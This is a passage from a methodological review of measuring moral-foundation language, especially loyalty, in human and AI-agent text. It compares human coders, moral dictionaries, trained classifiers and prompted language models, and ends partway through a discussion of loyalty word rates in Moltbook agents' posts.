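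They estimate that the average person misses about half of the loyalty texts (47 percent on Twitter, 52 percent on Reddit and 59 percent in the news collection) and wrongly marks 5 to 16 percent of the other texts as expressing loyalty. Among 1,000 Reddit comments of which 50 express loyalty, a typical coder would find about 24 and wrongly mark about 51 others. One person's labels are therefore a poor gold standard. But these figures assume that every text has a true label, so if two coders label a text differently because they perceive it differently, at least one of their labels still counts as an error.

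If coders disagree because they perceive the texts differently, the gold standard should keep the distribution of their labels. A text that three of five coders mark as loyalty would get 0.6 instead of "yes", and an automatic coder would have to match that proportion. *Learning Moral Diversity* goes further and models each coder's perspective separately. The choice of coders would also matter a great deal. The Twitter labels would record how a mostly liberal group of students, with low loyalty scores of their own, perceives loyalty. A more conservative group might mark more, fewer or different texts.

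In studies of agents, the choice between one label and the full distribution of coders' labels depends on whose view the coders are coding. If the question is what an agent's message expresses, one reading is usually better than the others, so it makes sense to aim for one label and report the uncertainty. Researchers can reduce that uncertainty by showing coders the agent's role, its group and the preceding messages, context that the Twitter coders often lacked. If the question is how people will react to the message, it makes sense to report the full distribution, because a majority vote would discard the minority's reactions.

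The rule for combining labels needs to be the same for every group of texts. In the worked example, the loyalty rate is 7.5 percent if a post counts when at least one coder marked it, and 2.5 percent if both coders must have marked it. Using the first rule for AI text and the second for human text would make loyalty look three times as common in the AI text, even if the two sets of texts were identical.

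Researchers can also test how much of the disagreement is error by giving coders some of the same texts again a few weeks later. A coder who contradicts their own earlier labels as often as other people's is probably guessing. If coders repeat their own labels but differ from each other in ways their moral profiles predict, it is more likely that they perceive the texts differently. This test needs coders with varied moral views, which recruiting by age or gender won't guarantee. *That is Unacceptable* found that moral profiles varied widely within demographic groups, so it grouped coders by their questionnaire answers instead.

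## Coding with word lists

A population of agents can write far more messages than people can read and label. The oldest alternative is to count words from a list. Graham and colleagues built the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) to compare sermons by liberal and conservative American pastors, and researchers still use it and its successors.

### From words to a score

The software splits a text into words, converts them to lower case and looks each one up in a list for each foundation. Some entries are stems, so that "tradition*" matches every word that starts with those letters. The score is usually a rate:

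rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × matches / total words

A 400-word message with three loyalty words would score 7.5. Graham and colleagues multiplied by 100 instead, which gives a percentage.

Another formula divides the matches for one foundation by the matches for all foundations, which can change which group scores higher. Suppose that, per 1,000 words, human posts contain 6 loyalty words and 24 other moral words, while AI posts contain 4 loyalty words and 6 others. The human posts contain more loyalty words, but these make up 20 percent of their moral words, compared with 40 percent in the AI posts. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Moral reckoning*, complain that researchers often don't justify their choice of formula. They add that some software removes common words such as "the" before measuring a text's length, which raises the number of matches per 1,000 words.

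### How the tools differ

| Tool | What it starts from | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Original MFD | 295 words and stems | Share of a text's words that match |
| MFD2 | 2,103 entries | Share of a text's words that match |
| Extended MFD (eMFD) | 3,270 words, each with a weight for every foundation | Average weight of the matching words |
| Distributed Dictionary Representation (DDR) | A few typical words per foundation | Similarity between the text and those words |
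| Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR) | Questionnaire items or vignettes | Similarity between the text and those items |
| FrameAxis | Lists of virtue and vice words | How closely a text's words align with a line from vice to virtue |
| Vec-tionary | The eMFD's weights | How closely a text's words align with a line fitted to those weights |

Graham and colleagues chose the words for the original MFD using thesauruses and discussions with colleagues. The list has separate virtue and vice sections for each foundation, and the version the GDELT Project uses to score news articles adds a category for general moral words. For the MFD2, researchers chose new words for each foundation, then used software to find others with similar meanings.

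The weights in the eMFD come from the crowd of coders who highlighted news passages. A word's loyalty weight is the number of times that coders looking for loyalty highlighted it, divided by the number of times they saw it. If they saw a word 100 times and highlighted it 12 times, its weight is 0.12. Every word has a weight for each of the five foundations, whereas the older lists mostly assign a word to one.

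The last four tools use embeddings, which represent words or sentences as lists of numbers. DDR averages the numbers for a text's words, does the same for a list of typical loyalty words, and calculates the cosine between the two averages. A text about "comrades" can therefore score high on loyalty even if that word isn't on the list. CCR compares whole sentences, so it can partly account for word order.

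A vec-tionary works like FrameAxis, which Kirgis used on models' justifications, but an algorithm adjusts the line for each foundation until words' positions along it match their eMFD weights as closely as possible. For each foundation, it scores a text's strength (the average size of its words' cosines to the line), valence (the plain average of the cosines) and ambivalence (their variance). A text with only two words, whose cosines to the care line were 0.3 and −0.3, would have a strength of 0.3, a valence of 0 and an ambivalence of 0.09. The valence alone would not show that the text contains both care and harm.

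### Scoring one sentence in two ways

Suppose an agent writes, "Our group will share the report with the other team, because hiding a safety problem from them would hurt people." A hypothetical fixed word list includes "group" and "team" under loyalty and "hurt" under care. The sentence has 20 words, so it scores 100 matches per 1,000 words for loyalty and 50 for care.

An imaginary weighted list also includes "safety":

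| Word | Care weight | Loyalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| group | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| team | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| safety | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| hurt | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.10 |

The fixed list codes this sentence as loyalty, while the weighted list codes it as care. Part of the difference comes from vocabulary, since the fixed list lacks "safety" and adding it would produce a tie. The rest comes from the weights, because "hurt" is a much stronger sign of care than "team" is of loyalty.

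The weighted list gives the better reading, care, but its scores don't depend on what the sentence means. Changing "will share" to "won't share" would make the sentence nonsense and leave every score the same.

Text length also affects the two methods differently. If the same four words appeared in a 200-word message with no other listed words, the loyalty rate would fall from 100 to 10, while the average weight would stay at 0.10. An eMFD average shows which foundations a text's listed words are most associated with, but it is a poor measure of how much moral language the text contains.

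### Where word counts go wrong

Most errors arise because a word list doesn't account for the words around a match. The table's examples of word sense and quotation come from German political texts that Rehbein and colleagues discuss, and the others are invented.

| Failure | Example | What the list records |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "Non-profit journalism needs legal certainty" | Authority, because of "legal" |
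| Negation | "Nobody here betrayed the group" | A violation of loyalty |
| Quotation | A conservative says that the Greens were calling for "fair digital markets" | Fairness, as if it were the speaker's own value |
| Topic mistaken for stance | "The team has four members and meets on Mondays" | Loyalty, if "team" or "members" is listed |
| Prefix matching | "This step traditionally takes an hour" | Authority, because of "tradition*" |

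Mistaking a topic for a stance is a particular risk with agents, because they often work in teams and write about who is doing what. An agent can mention its group in every message without showing loyalty to it.

Even when a word is clearly moral, counting it does not show what the writer means by it. In *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, Kraft and Klemmensen (2023) took sentences with moral words from speeches by American and British politicians, removed the moral words and compared what was left. Liberals and conservatives used similar moral words in different contexts. The difference was greater for loyalty in the United States and for fairness in Britain.

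Word rates are also coarse in short texts. In a ten-word message, the lowest possible rate above zero is 100 per 1,000 words. If loyalty words make up 5 of every 1,000 words and occur independently, about 90 percent of 20-word messages will contain none (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90), as will about 37 percent of 200-word messages.

A text can also express a moral concern and still score zero for it. Human coders labelled "preserving Germany's cultural identity" as loyalty, but the phrase did not raise the loyalty score in any dictionary that Rehbein and colleagues tested.

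Embedding methods avoid most zero scores because they can score words that aren't on any list, but they don't solve the other problems. Adding "not" barely changes the average of a text's word embeddings, and opposites such as "loyal" and "disloyal" often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts.

### Comparing dictionaries with human coders

Rehbein and colleagues took the passages on migration, media and culture from six parties' manifestos for the 2021 German election, which gave them 18 texts with 17,881 words and punctuation marks in total. Two trained coders highlighted the values, acts and goals that a party presented as moral or immoral. One found 1,084 and the other 1,144. Four coders then assigned foundations to the highlighted phrases. At least three agreed on a label for 79.7 percent of the phrases, and all four did for 50.6 percent.

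The researchers scored the same texts with the original MFD, the MFD2, the eMFD and a dictionary made for political texts, which has German and English versions. They machine-translated the manifestos for the English dictionaries.

The two human coders' scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.98 for care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The coders found no purity in the manifestos, although the dictionaries did, partly because the original MFD lists "sickness" and one manifesto discussed sick pay for artists. No dictionary correlated significantly with the coders on all four remaining foundations. The English political dictionary did best, with significant correlations for care, fairness and loyalty. Its German version had only weakly significant correlations for two foundations, even though it needed no translation.

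The dictionaries didn't agree with each other much either. The original MFD and the MFD2, which extends it, correlated significantly only for fairness and loyalty. Results were worse when the researchers divided word counts by the number of moral words instead of the length of the text.

Vocabulary explains much of this. Only about 20 percent of the highlighted phrases named an abstract value such as freedom. Most described acts or goals in ordinary words, such as "barrier-free accessibility", which coders labelled as fairness.

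Rehbein and colleagues conclude that dictionaries are not a valid way to study morality in text. They show convincingly that dictionaries miss relevant phrases, but their evidence from correlations is weaker. With 18 texts, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so some of the reported failures may be moderate correlations. The human benchmark may also be inflated. The two coders chose phrases separately, but the same group of four apparently assigned the foundation labels, which would make the two sets of scores more alike.

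### Comparing the tools with each other

Stecker and Hopp (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, which covers 810 manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries. They scored nearly a million sentences with the original MFD, the MFD2, the eMFD, DDR, CCR and MoralBERT, a set of trained classifiers, and averaged the scores for each manifesto. Hopp also led the development of the eMFD.

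On English texts and translations, the tools' scores were almost unrelated. The only notable correlation was between the original MFD and the MFD2, which share much of their vocabulary. The tools also disagreed about how the foundations relate to each other:

| Tool | Correlations between foundation scores | Spread of scores relative to their average |
|---|---|---|
| Original MFD | Close to zero | 0.93 |
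| MFD2 | Close to zero | 0.89 |
| eMFD | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5, some negative between virtue and vice | 0.19 |
| DDR | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.07 |
| CCR | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.57 |
| MoralBERT | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.19 |

DDR's foundation scores are so similar that they barely distinguish loyalty from care. eMFD scores may vary little because they are averaged over matching words, which hides differences in how often those words occur. Because of these correlations, a researcher looking for the individualizing and binding clusters in the same texts could find one general factor with DDR and might find no factors at all with the original MFD.

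Stecker and Hopp then tested whether the choice of tool changes a substantive result. They adapted an earlier study of whether parties' cultural positions predict their moral language, using 92 manifestos. Some tools showed a relationship where others showed none. More traditionalist and nationalist parties appeared to use less fairness language when it was measured with the dictionaries, but more when it was measured with CCR.

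Translation also changed the scores. Stecker and Hopp compared each manifesto's scores in its original language with those of its English translation, using the version of each tool in the matching language. The correlations were mostly around 0.6 for CCR but ranged from 0 to just above 0.5 for the original MFD.

They advise researchers to justify their choice of tool, check older findings against newer methods, and validate the tool again for each language and use. For work in several languages, they favour CCR because researchers can use existing translations of questionnaires. They would also choose between tools by testing which best predicts outcomes such as voter turnout or message sharing.

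They also recommend matching the tool to the task. Someone collecting texts for human coders to read should prefer a tool that gives high scores freely, since coders can discard false matches but never see the texts a tool misses. (The article calls this putting precision over recall, but it favors recall.) For statistical models, they suggest the eMFD or MoralBERT, partly because their scores for different foundations are less correlated. Lower correlation is convenient but isn't evidence of accuracy, since random scores would also have low correlations.

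The study shows that the tools can't all be right, but it doesn't show which one is. CCR did best in the only check against human labels, but those labels were for "traditional morality", which is not one of the foundations. The study also used party manifestos, which are formal documents, so the tools might rank differently on an agent's short messages.

### When errors average out and when they don't

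Anyone can read a dictionary's word list, see which words produced a result and get the same score years later. Scoring a million messages this way costs almost nothing. A hosted language model is harder to inspect, and its developer may change or withdraw it.

Researchers using dictionaries have also found plausible patterns in large collections of text. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, reports that differences between liberal and conservative pastors' sermons matched Graham and colleagues' predictions on every foundation except loyalty. Kraft (2018), in *Measuring Morality in Political Attitude Expression*, found systematic ideological differences in Americans' open-ended survey answers. *The moral compass of politics*, a dissertation that developed and validated dictionaries in French, German, Italian and Spanish, also found predictable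 ideological patterns in European parties' language.

However, results also depend on the type of text. Graham and colleagues chose sermons after their dictionary failed to detect distinctive moral content in candidates' convention speeches. In their review of this research, Wang and Inbar note that results for political texts have been inconsistent and have depended on the dictionary.

The average score for a large collection can be precise even when nearly every individual score is useless, because chance errors shrink as the collection grows. Ten thousand 20-word messages contain 200,000 words, which at 5 matches per 1,000 words gives about 1,000 matches. If the matches were independent, chance would typically shift that total by only about 3 percent.

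Averaging over more text does not reduce systematic errors. Suppose a list finds 30 percent of loyalty expressions and adds 2 false matches per 1,000 words in every text. If one group of writers expresses loyalty 10 times per 1,000 words and another 5 times, they will score 5 and 3.5. The first group still scores higher, but the measured difference is 1.5 instead of 5.

Suppose people and agents both express loyalty 5 times per 1,000 words, and the word list correctly matches 1.5 of these for each group. If agents write more about teams and members, they might produce 6 false matches where people produce 2. People would then score 3.5 and agents 7.5, so agents would seem more than twice as loyal. A larger sample would only make this wrong result look more certain. Differences in vocabulary can have the same effect. If agents write "loyalty" where people write "she had my back", the list will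 match a larger share of the agents' expressions of loyalty.

This problem could affect any comparison of human and AI text that relies on a word list, including one that used posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It would help to have coders read the listed words in context and rate the passages without knowing their source, as the sermon study did. If the share of false matches differs between human and AI text, the raw rates are not comparable. Coders also need to read some passages that contain no listed words, because checking only the matches can't reveal what the list missed.

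## Coding with trained classifiers and prompted language models

A word list gives "team" the same score in every sentence. Trained classifiers and prompted language models take the surrounding words into account, so they can in principle distinguish a sentence about betraying a team from one about a team meeting. A classifier learns its coding rule from texts that people have labelled, whereas a prompted model gets the rule as an instruction.

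### From a text to a label

Most moral-foundation classifiers start from BERT or a related model, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Researchers add a layer that converts those numbers into a probability for each foundation, then fine-tune the network, adjusting it so that the probabilities match the human labels as closely as possible. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* introduced a set of five such models, one per foundation. In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Saitis, Kalimeri and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. On texts like those, their classifier's average F1 score was 11 to 32 percent higher than the scores of word lists, word embeddings and GPT-4 with no examples. Zangari and colleagues' ME2-BERT (2025) also uses information about the events and emotions in a text.

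A prompted model needs no training on moral labels. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska told each model that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it to mark each of the five foundations as true or false for one text at a time. Their prompt named the foundations but did not define them, so the labels depended on what each model already associated with names such as "loyalty/betrayal".

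Other researchers add definitions and worked examples to the prompt. Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, did this for posts about vaccination and also had the model record who acts and who is affected. In a post that promises to "fight Biden's authoritative COVID-19 vaccine mandate", Biden is the negative actor and "we" are the negative target. Recording these roles would be useful for coding text written by agents, because it distinguishes an agent that betrays its team from one that complains of betrayal. However, the human annotators saw the model's label and explanation before they decided whether the label was right, so the explanation may have persuaded them to agree in some cases.

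On the Reddit collection, *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that asking about all five foundations in one prompt, rather than each separately, raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the foundation. For authority, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43. Adding definitions, examples, reasoning or dictionary words brought no significant further improvement.

Chen and colleagues think the single prompt works better because foundations tend to occur together. When they asked about one foundation but told the model which of the other four were present, F1 rose by a similar amount. This is a problem for anyone studying how the foundations relate to each other. If a coder is more likely to mark loyalty after marking authority, part of the correlation between the two comes from the coder. A researcher looking for a binding cluster in agents' messages should check that it also appears when each foundation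 is coded with a separate prompt.

### Why an accurate coder can have a poor F1

Precision is the share of the texts a coder marks that really express the foundation. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of the texts expressing it that the coder finds. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, is a poor measure of how well a coder detects a rare foundation. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) reports that at least one coder marked loyalty in 7.7 percent of the Reddit collection's comments about US politics. Suppose 77 of 1,000 comments express loyalty. The table compares a program that never marks loyalty with a coder that has the error rates *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) reports for Claude Sonnet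 4 on the whole Reddit collection.

| | Never marks loyalty | Claude Sonnet 4's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty comments found | 0 of 77 | 36 of 77 |
| Other comments wrongly marked | 0 of 923 | 92 of 923 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Precision | Undefined | 0.28 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.47 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.35 |

The useless program has higher accuracy but a lower F1. However, F1 also changes with how common the foundation is. If 400 of the 1,000 comments expressed loyalty, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.58, so a fall in F1 from one collection to another doesn't prove the coder has become worse. AUC, the chance that a random loyalty text gets a higher score than a random other text, doesn't depend on how common loyalty is.

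### Ranking language models among human coders

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (July 2025) concluded that language models detect moral content in general reasonably well but miss most expressions of loyalty and sanctity. In August, the same two researchers reported that the models miss far less than people do. The two studies differ mainly in how the researchers decided which labels were true.

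The July study counted a text as expressing loyalty if any coder had marked it. The August study covered over 250,000 annotations of more than 100,000 texts from the same Twitter and Reddit collections and the news collection. It estimated each text's true label together with how often each coder misses a foundation that is present and how often each coder marks one that is absent. The probability that a text expresses loyalty is proportional to the overall share of texts that express loyalty, multiplied by the probability of each coder's answer if the text does express it.

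Suppose that 10 percent of texts express loyalty. Anna finds 80 percent of them and wrongly marks 5 percent of the others, while Ben finds 40 percent and wrongly marks 10 percent. If Anna marks a text and Ben doesn't, the calculation is:

- Loyalty: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.048
- Not loyalty: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0405

The probability of loyalty is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.0405), or 54 percent. If only Ben marks the text, the probability is 9 percent. The July rule would count both texts as loyalty and a strict majority vote would count neither, because neither rule accounts for which coder is more reliable.

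Skorski and Landowska ranked each language model alongside the human coders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick reached at least the 75th percentile in 38 of 45 combinations of model, collection and foundation. For loyalty, they ranged from the 75th to the 93rd percentile. GPT-5 mini, tested only on news, was at the 45th percentile for loyalty. The Reddit percentiles are based on only six people, so overtaking one person raises a model by about 14 percentile points.

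The next table averages the published error rates over the three main models and three collections.

| Foundation | Missed by models | Missed by people | Wrongly marked by models | Wrongly marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 10% | 51% | 20% | 9% |
| Fairness | 22% | 46% | 18% | 11% |
| Loyalty | 18% | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| Authority | 20% | 55% | 18% | 12% |
| Sanctity | 25% | 59% | 7% | 8% |

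The models miss far fewer moral foundations than people do but wrongly mark more, except for sanctity. They do worst at deciding whether a text has any moral content. On Reddit text, DeepSeek and Llama ranked at the 14th percentile on this, apparently last. An example from Claude suggests why: it marked care, fairness and authority in a comment that told someone to report a stolen cat to the police.

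A coder can rank high and still give a very wrong estimate of how common loyalty is. In the earlier example of 1,000 Reddit comments, 50 of them expressing loyalty, a typical person marked about 75. A coder with Claude's error rates from the August study would find 46 of the 50 but wrongly mark 185 others, for a total of 231. Its balanced accuracy would be 86 percent, compared with the person's 71 percent, yet it would report a loyalty rate of 23 percent when the true rate was 5 percent. A study in which people coded human posts and Claude coded AI posts would find about three times as much loyalty in the AI posts, even if both sets expressed loyalty equally often.

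### How much depends on the definition of truth

For loyalty on Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 53.5 percent of true cases under the July rule and 8.7 percent under the August method. Under the July rule, one careless coder is enough to make a text a true case, and the text then counts as a miss if the model doesn't label it. The August method largely corrects this, so it is the better guide to the coders' relative skill.

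The method Skorski and Landowska use has its own circularity, however, because the language model is one of the coders whose labels help determine the truth it is judged against. This matters little when many people have labelled each text, but news segments have so few human annotations that the model may supply almost half the evidence. Estimating the truth from the human labels alone and then scoring the model against it would avoid this problem. The method also assumes that coders make errors independently. If the word "nation" misleads both a person and the model, the calculation counts their shared mistake as two separate pieces of evidence for loyalty.

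Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert review posts in which the models had marked much more moral content than people had. The expert agreed with the models in most cases, which is useful evidence that human labels are incomplete. But the review covered only those posts, so it can't show how often the models miss moral content that people notice. Some of the models' labels are also strained. In one published example, Claude marked sanctity because a commenter supposedly treated a therapist's confidentiality as sacred.

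The July comparison with trained classifiers is easier to interpret because it used the same rule for both methods. A classifier trained on Reddit comments had an F1 of 0.54 for loyalty on other Reddit comments, compared with 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4. On Twitter, the figures were 0.70 and 0.43. Part of this advantage may come from the classifier's probabilities, which let researchers choose the cutoff that yields the best F1. The language models gave only a yes or a no. The classifier had also learned from labels made under the same rule, which tends to count stray marks.

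### New topics and new platforms

The classifier loses much of its advantage on unfamiliar text. When Skórski and Landowska trained it on one platform and tested it on the other, its loyalty F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.39 on Reddit and from 0.70 to 0.54 on Twitter. On Reddit, it was then no better than Claude.

In September 2026, Fu and Rizoiu made a wider comparison that included their own classifier, CHARM. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on moral labels, the phrases people had picked out as reasons for those labels, and hate-speech labels. The table shows AUC averaged over the foundations. The prompted model is GPT-4o-mini with Chen and colleagues' prompt. Mformer and CHARM had both been trained on texts from the first three collections.

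| Coder | Twitter | Reddit | News | Debate arguments | Everyday rules | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mformer | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| CHARM | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Mformer does almost as well on debate arguments as on tweets but much worse on short statements of everyday rules. Measured by F1, its performance falls more sharply, from 0.77 on Twitter to between 0.43 and 0.52 on the three unfamiliar collections. Rarity explains some of that fall, since loyalty appears in 37 percent of the Twitter training texts but only 8 percent of the arguments.

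The prompted model performs worse than both classifiers on familiar collections, but as well as or better than Mformer on all the unfamiliar ones. Its best result, on the vignettes, is the least informative because the vignettes are unusually clear by design and the model may have seen them in training.

Fine-tuning a general language model on human labels can make it worse at coding moral foundations. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 examples and found that it often did worse on new kinds of text than the same model given only a prompt, especially for loyalty and sanctity. Even when they used 30,000 examples, the model without fine-tuning still coded best in 12 of 20 combinations of foundation and text collection. The fine-tuned model had probably learned patterns specific to the training collections along with the moral distinctions.

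One remedy is to make the source of a text hard to detect. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) adds a second classifier that predicts which collection a text came from. Training adjusts the BERT network to produce numbers that make this prediction difficult but still allow the first classifier to identify the foundations. A third component keeps the network from discarding too much of the text's content. In comparisons of human and AI text, if AI agents express loyalty differently, hiding the source may also hide part of the difference that the study is meant to measure.

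The safest approach is to check the coder on the new texts. Before using CHARM on tweets about COVID-19, Fu and Rizoiu had three people label 100 of them without seeing its predictions. CHARM's AUC was 0.84, and its average precision, a stricter measure for rare labels, was 0.56. A hundred tweets are enough to reveal a serious failure, but they include too few examples of a rare foundation to measure the coder's error rate on that foundation well.

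### Do the labels survive translation?

Some agents write in other languages, but nearly all the labelled collections are in English. Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 posts from the Twitter and Reddit collections into Polish, for about $200. He then trained one simple classifier on the English versions and another on the Polish ones, using the same labels. For loyalty, AUC fell from 0.785 in English to 0.775 in Polish on Reddit, and from 0.806 to 0.792 on Twitter. The drop was largest for authority, at 0.016 on Reddit and 0.019 on Twitter.

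The losses are small, and translation seems to affect a classifier's performance much less than it affects dictionary scores, which Stecker and Hopp found could change almost completely. But no Polish speakers labelled the translations, so the experiment shows only that a classifier can recover English-speaking coders' labels from Polish text. Polish readers might see different foundations in it.

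Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to differences in how Polish culture expresses it. The design can't support this, because the Polish posts are translations and have the same labels as the originals. The gap must come from the translation or from how well the classifier handles Polish. Some translations got the tone wrong. For example, a neutral phrase about "sleeping with" someone became coarse in Polish, which could affect a label such as sanctity.

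### Is shared ambiguity the reason for disagreement?

When a model and a person label a text differently, the text may allow both readings. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make a strong case that this explains much of the disagreement. They took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label 100 texts for each. The three authors, all PhD students, labelled the same texts without discussing them.

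Models agreed more with people on tasks where people agreed more with each other. On the seven more reliable tasks, the average Krippendorff's alpha among people was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the average among people was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Moral rhetoric, the only explicitly moral task, was in the more reliable group, with an alpha of 0.46 among people.

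Models also disagreed with people more often on the texts where people disagreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one person's labels and divided the texts by whether the other two people agreed. On the more reliable tasks, models matched the third person 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 percent when they didn't. If people had disagreed only because of random slips, the models would have matched the third person about equally often in both groups. In another test, on one of the less reliable tasks, clearer coding rules raised alpha among the people from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

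Models and people aren't necessarily interchangeable as coders, even though they share some difficulties, partly because of vague instructions. Suppose a person and a model disagree about whether loyalty is present in 15 of 100 texts. They agree 85 percent of the time whether the disagreements go both ways or the model marks loyalty in all 15, but in the second case the model's loyalty rate is 15 points higher than the person's. Agreement coefficients can't rule out this kind of one-sided error, which would distort a comparison of loyalty rates.

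*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also gives direct evidence of a shared bias. It found that language models agree with each other more than with manual annotations, and that random variation can't explain the difference. If ambiguity were the only cause of disagreement, a model should disagree with other models about as often as with people. Choosing the model and prompt with the best F1 did not reliably reduce the bias.

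The human benchmark in the political science tasks also favoured the models. The three coders had no training in the tasks, and Nakamura and colleagues drafted the coding rules with help from GPT-5.5, which was one of the 13 models. They acknowledge that trained coders would probably agree with each other more. They also tested moral rhetoric as a single category, so their results don't show whether models and people confuse loyalty with fairness in the same places.

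### When the coder and the writer are related

If Claude codes messages that Claude wrote, the coder and the writer may share associations. A model that tends to write "our team" as a friendly formula may be especially likely to code it as loyalty, or may ignore the phrase because it is so familiar. Testing the coder against human labels on human-written text can't reveal either error.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) tested whether language models that code personality traits give higher scores to models from their own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the same pairs of answers by different models, with GPT models as a neutral comparison. Switching the coder from Gemini to Claude lowered the trait scores of Gemini models by an average of 0.025 and raised those of Claude models by 0.016. These shifts are small but consistent with a family bias. The bias was concentrated in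 particular traits, with significant shifts for 17 of 40 traits in Gemini models and 13 of 40 in Claude models. Nobody appears to have tested loyalty, where the bias could be absent or among the largest.

A simple precaution is to use a coder from outside the group under study. Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4o to score other models' moral advice partly because it was not one of the 17 models they were testing. This removes direct favouritism but not the biases that models from different developers share. In Contreras's personality study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness matched ratings by other models much better than ratings by people, which shows how serious shared biases can be. Detecting a bias that all the available models have requires labels from people who don't know which texts AI wrote.

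### Has anyone validated a coder on AI-written text?

No published study appears to have checked a moral-foundation coder against blind human labels on messages that AI agents wrote while working, though a few come close.

The nearest is ValEval-MFT, a test set that Chen and colleagues used. It includes 1,000 paragraphs written by a language model and labelled as following a foundation, opposing it or being unrelated to it. With their prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 91 percent of edited versions of these paragraphs. But the paragraphs come from *Denevil* (2023), which had ChatGPT write short stories in which someone violates a stated moral principle. Moral content is the main subject of these stories, whereas an agent might mention its team in passing while reporting a bug. GPT-4o-mini also came from the same developer as ChatGPT. On another part of the test set, with stories from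 a different source, accuracy fell to 60 percent.

CLAVE combines both methods to code models' open-ended answers. A large model first picks out the value concepts in an answer, and a small fine-tuned model then matches them to a chosen theory. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) uses it because large models tend to be biased towards common values and small ones handle unfamiliar wording poorly. Although CLAVE was designed for AI text, it did worse than Chen and colleagues' prompt on the edited paragraphs.

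Other checks on AI text cover something narrower than the moral foundations. In Jung and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 100 pieces of models' advice and matched GPT-4o 88 percent of the time, but they judged only whether the advice supported a given action. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, 39 people gave AI-written vignettes an average rating of 3.31, close to the 3.45 they gave the originals. These ratings support the quality of the vignettes but don't measure how well a program would code them.

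Error rates on human text are a poor substitute for error rates on agents' messages. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 9 percent of the instances of loyalty on Reddit and 45 percent in the news collection, though people wrote both. Agents' messages may differ from either collection at least as much as the two differ from each other. Until someone measures the errors on agents' messages, a high loyalty rate in them could reflect what the agents wrote or the coder's mistakes.

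## What coding of AI text has found, and whose values it shows

Two large studies from 2026 compared the moral language in AI and human text. One counted words in agents' posts, and the other ran a trained classifier on conversations with ChatGPT. Both found more loyalty language in the AI text, which is the second half of the loyalty puzzle. Neither study reports having people check its moral scores on the AI text, so the result depends heavily on what those scores measure.

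### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a close copy of the forum site Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, vote and join topic communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer and give it access to files, a browser and other tools. An agent that handles its owner's email can also post on Moltbook. OpenClaw wakes the agent at regular intervals to read the feed and decide whether to post, comment or vote.

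About 1.6 million agents had registered by February 2, but only about 21,000 had posted. Meta bought the network in March. By April it had 15 million comments and more than 200,000 agents with verified owners, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

Owners claim a Moltbook agent by posting a tweet, which publicly links the agent to their Twitter account. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, used this link to match 10,659 agents to their owners. They collected the agents' 44,588 posts from Moltbook's first week and up to ten recent tweets from each owner, excluding retweets, replies and the tweets that claimed an agent.

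### Two and a half times as many loyalty words

Luo and colleagues pooled the text separately for each agent and each owner, then scored it with a word list for each foundation. The table shows the average number of matches per 1,000 words.

| Foundation | Agents | Owners | Agents divided by owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.33 | 1.64 | 2.65 |
| Fairness | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Loyalty | 4.13 | 1.62 | 2.55 |
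| Authority | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.68 |
| Sanctity | 1.14 | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| All five | 11.89 | 6.18 | 1.92 |

Loyalty words were about two and a half times as frequent in the agents' posts. It would be easy to conclude that agents have a strongly binding morality, but they used nearly twice as many moral words of all kinds. The binding foundations' share of those words was slightly lower for agents:

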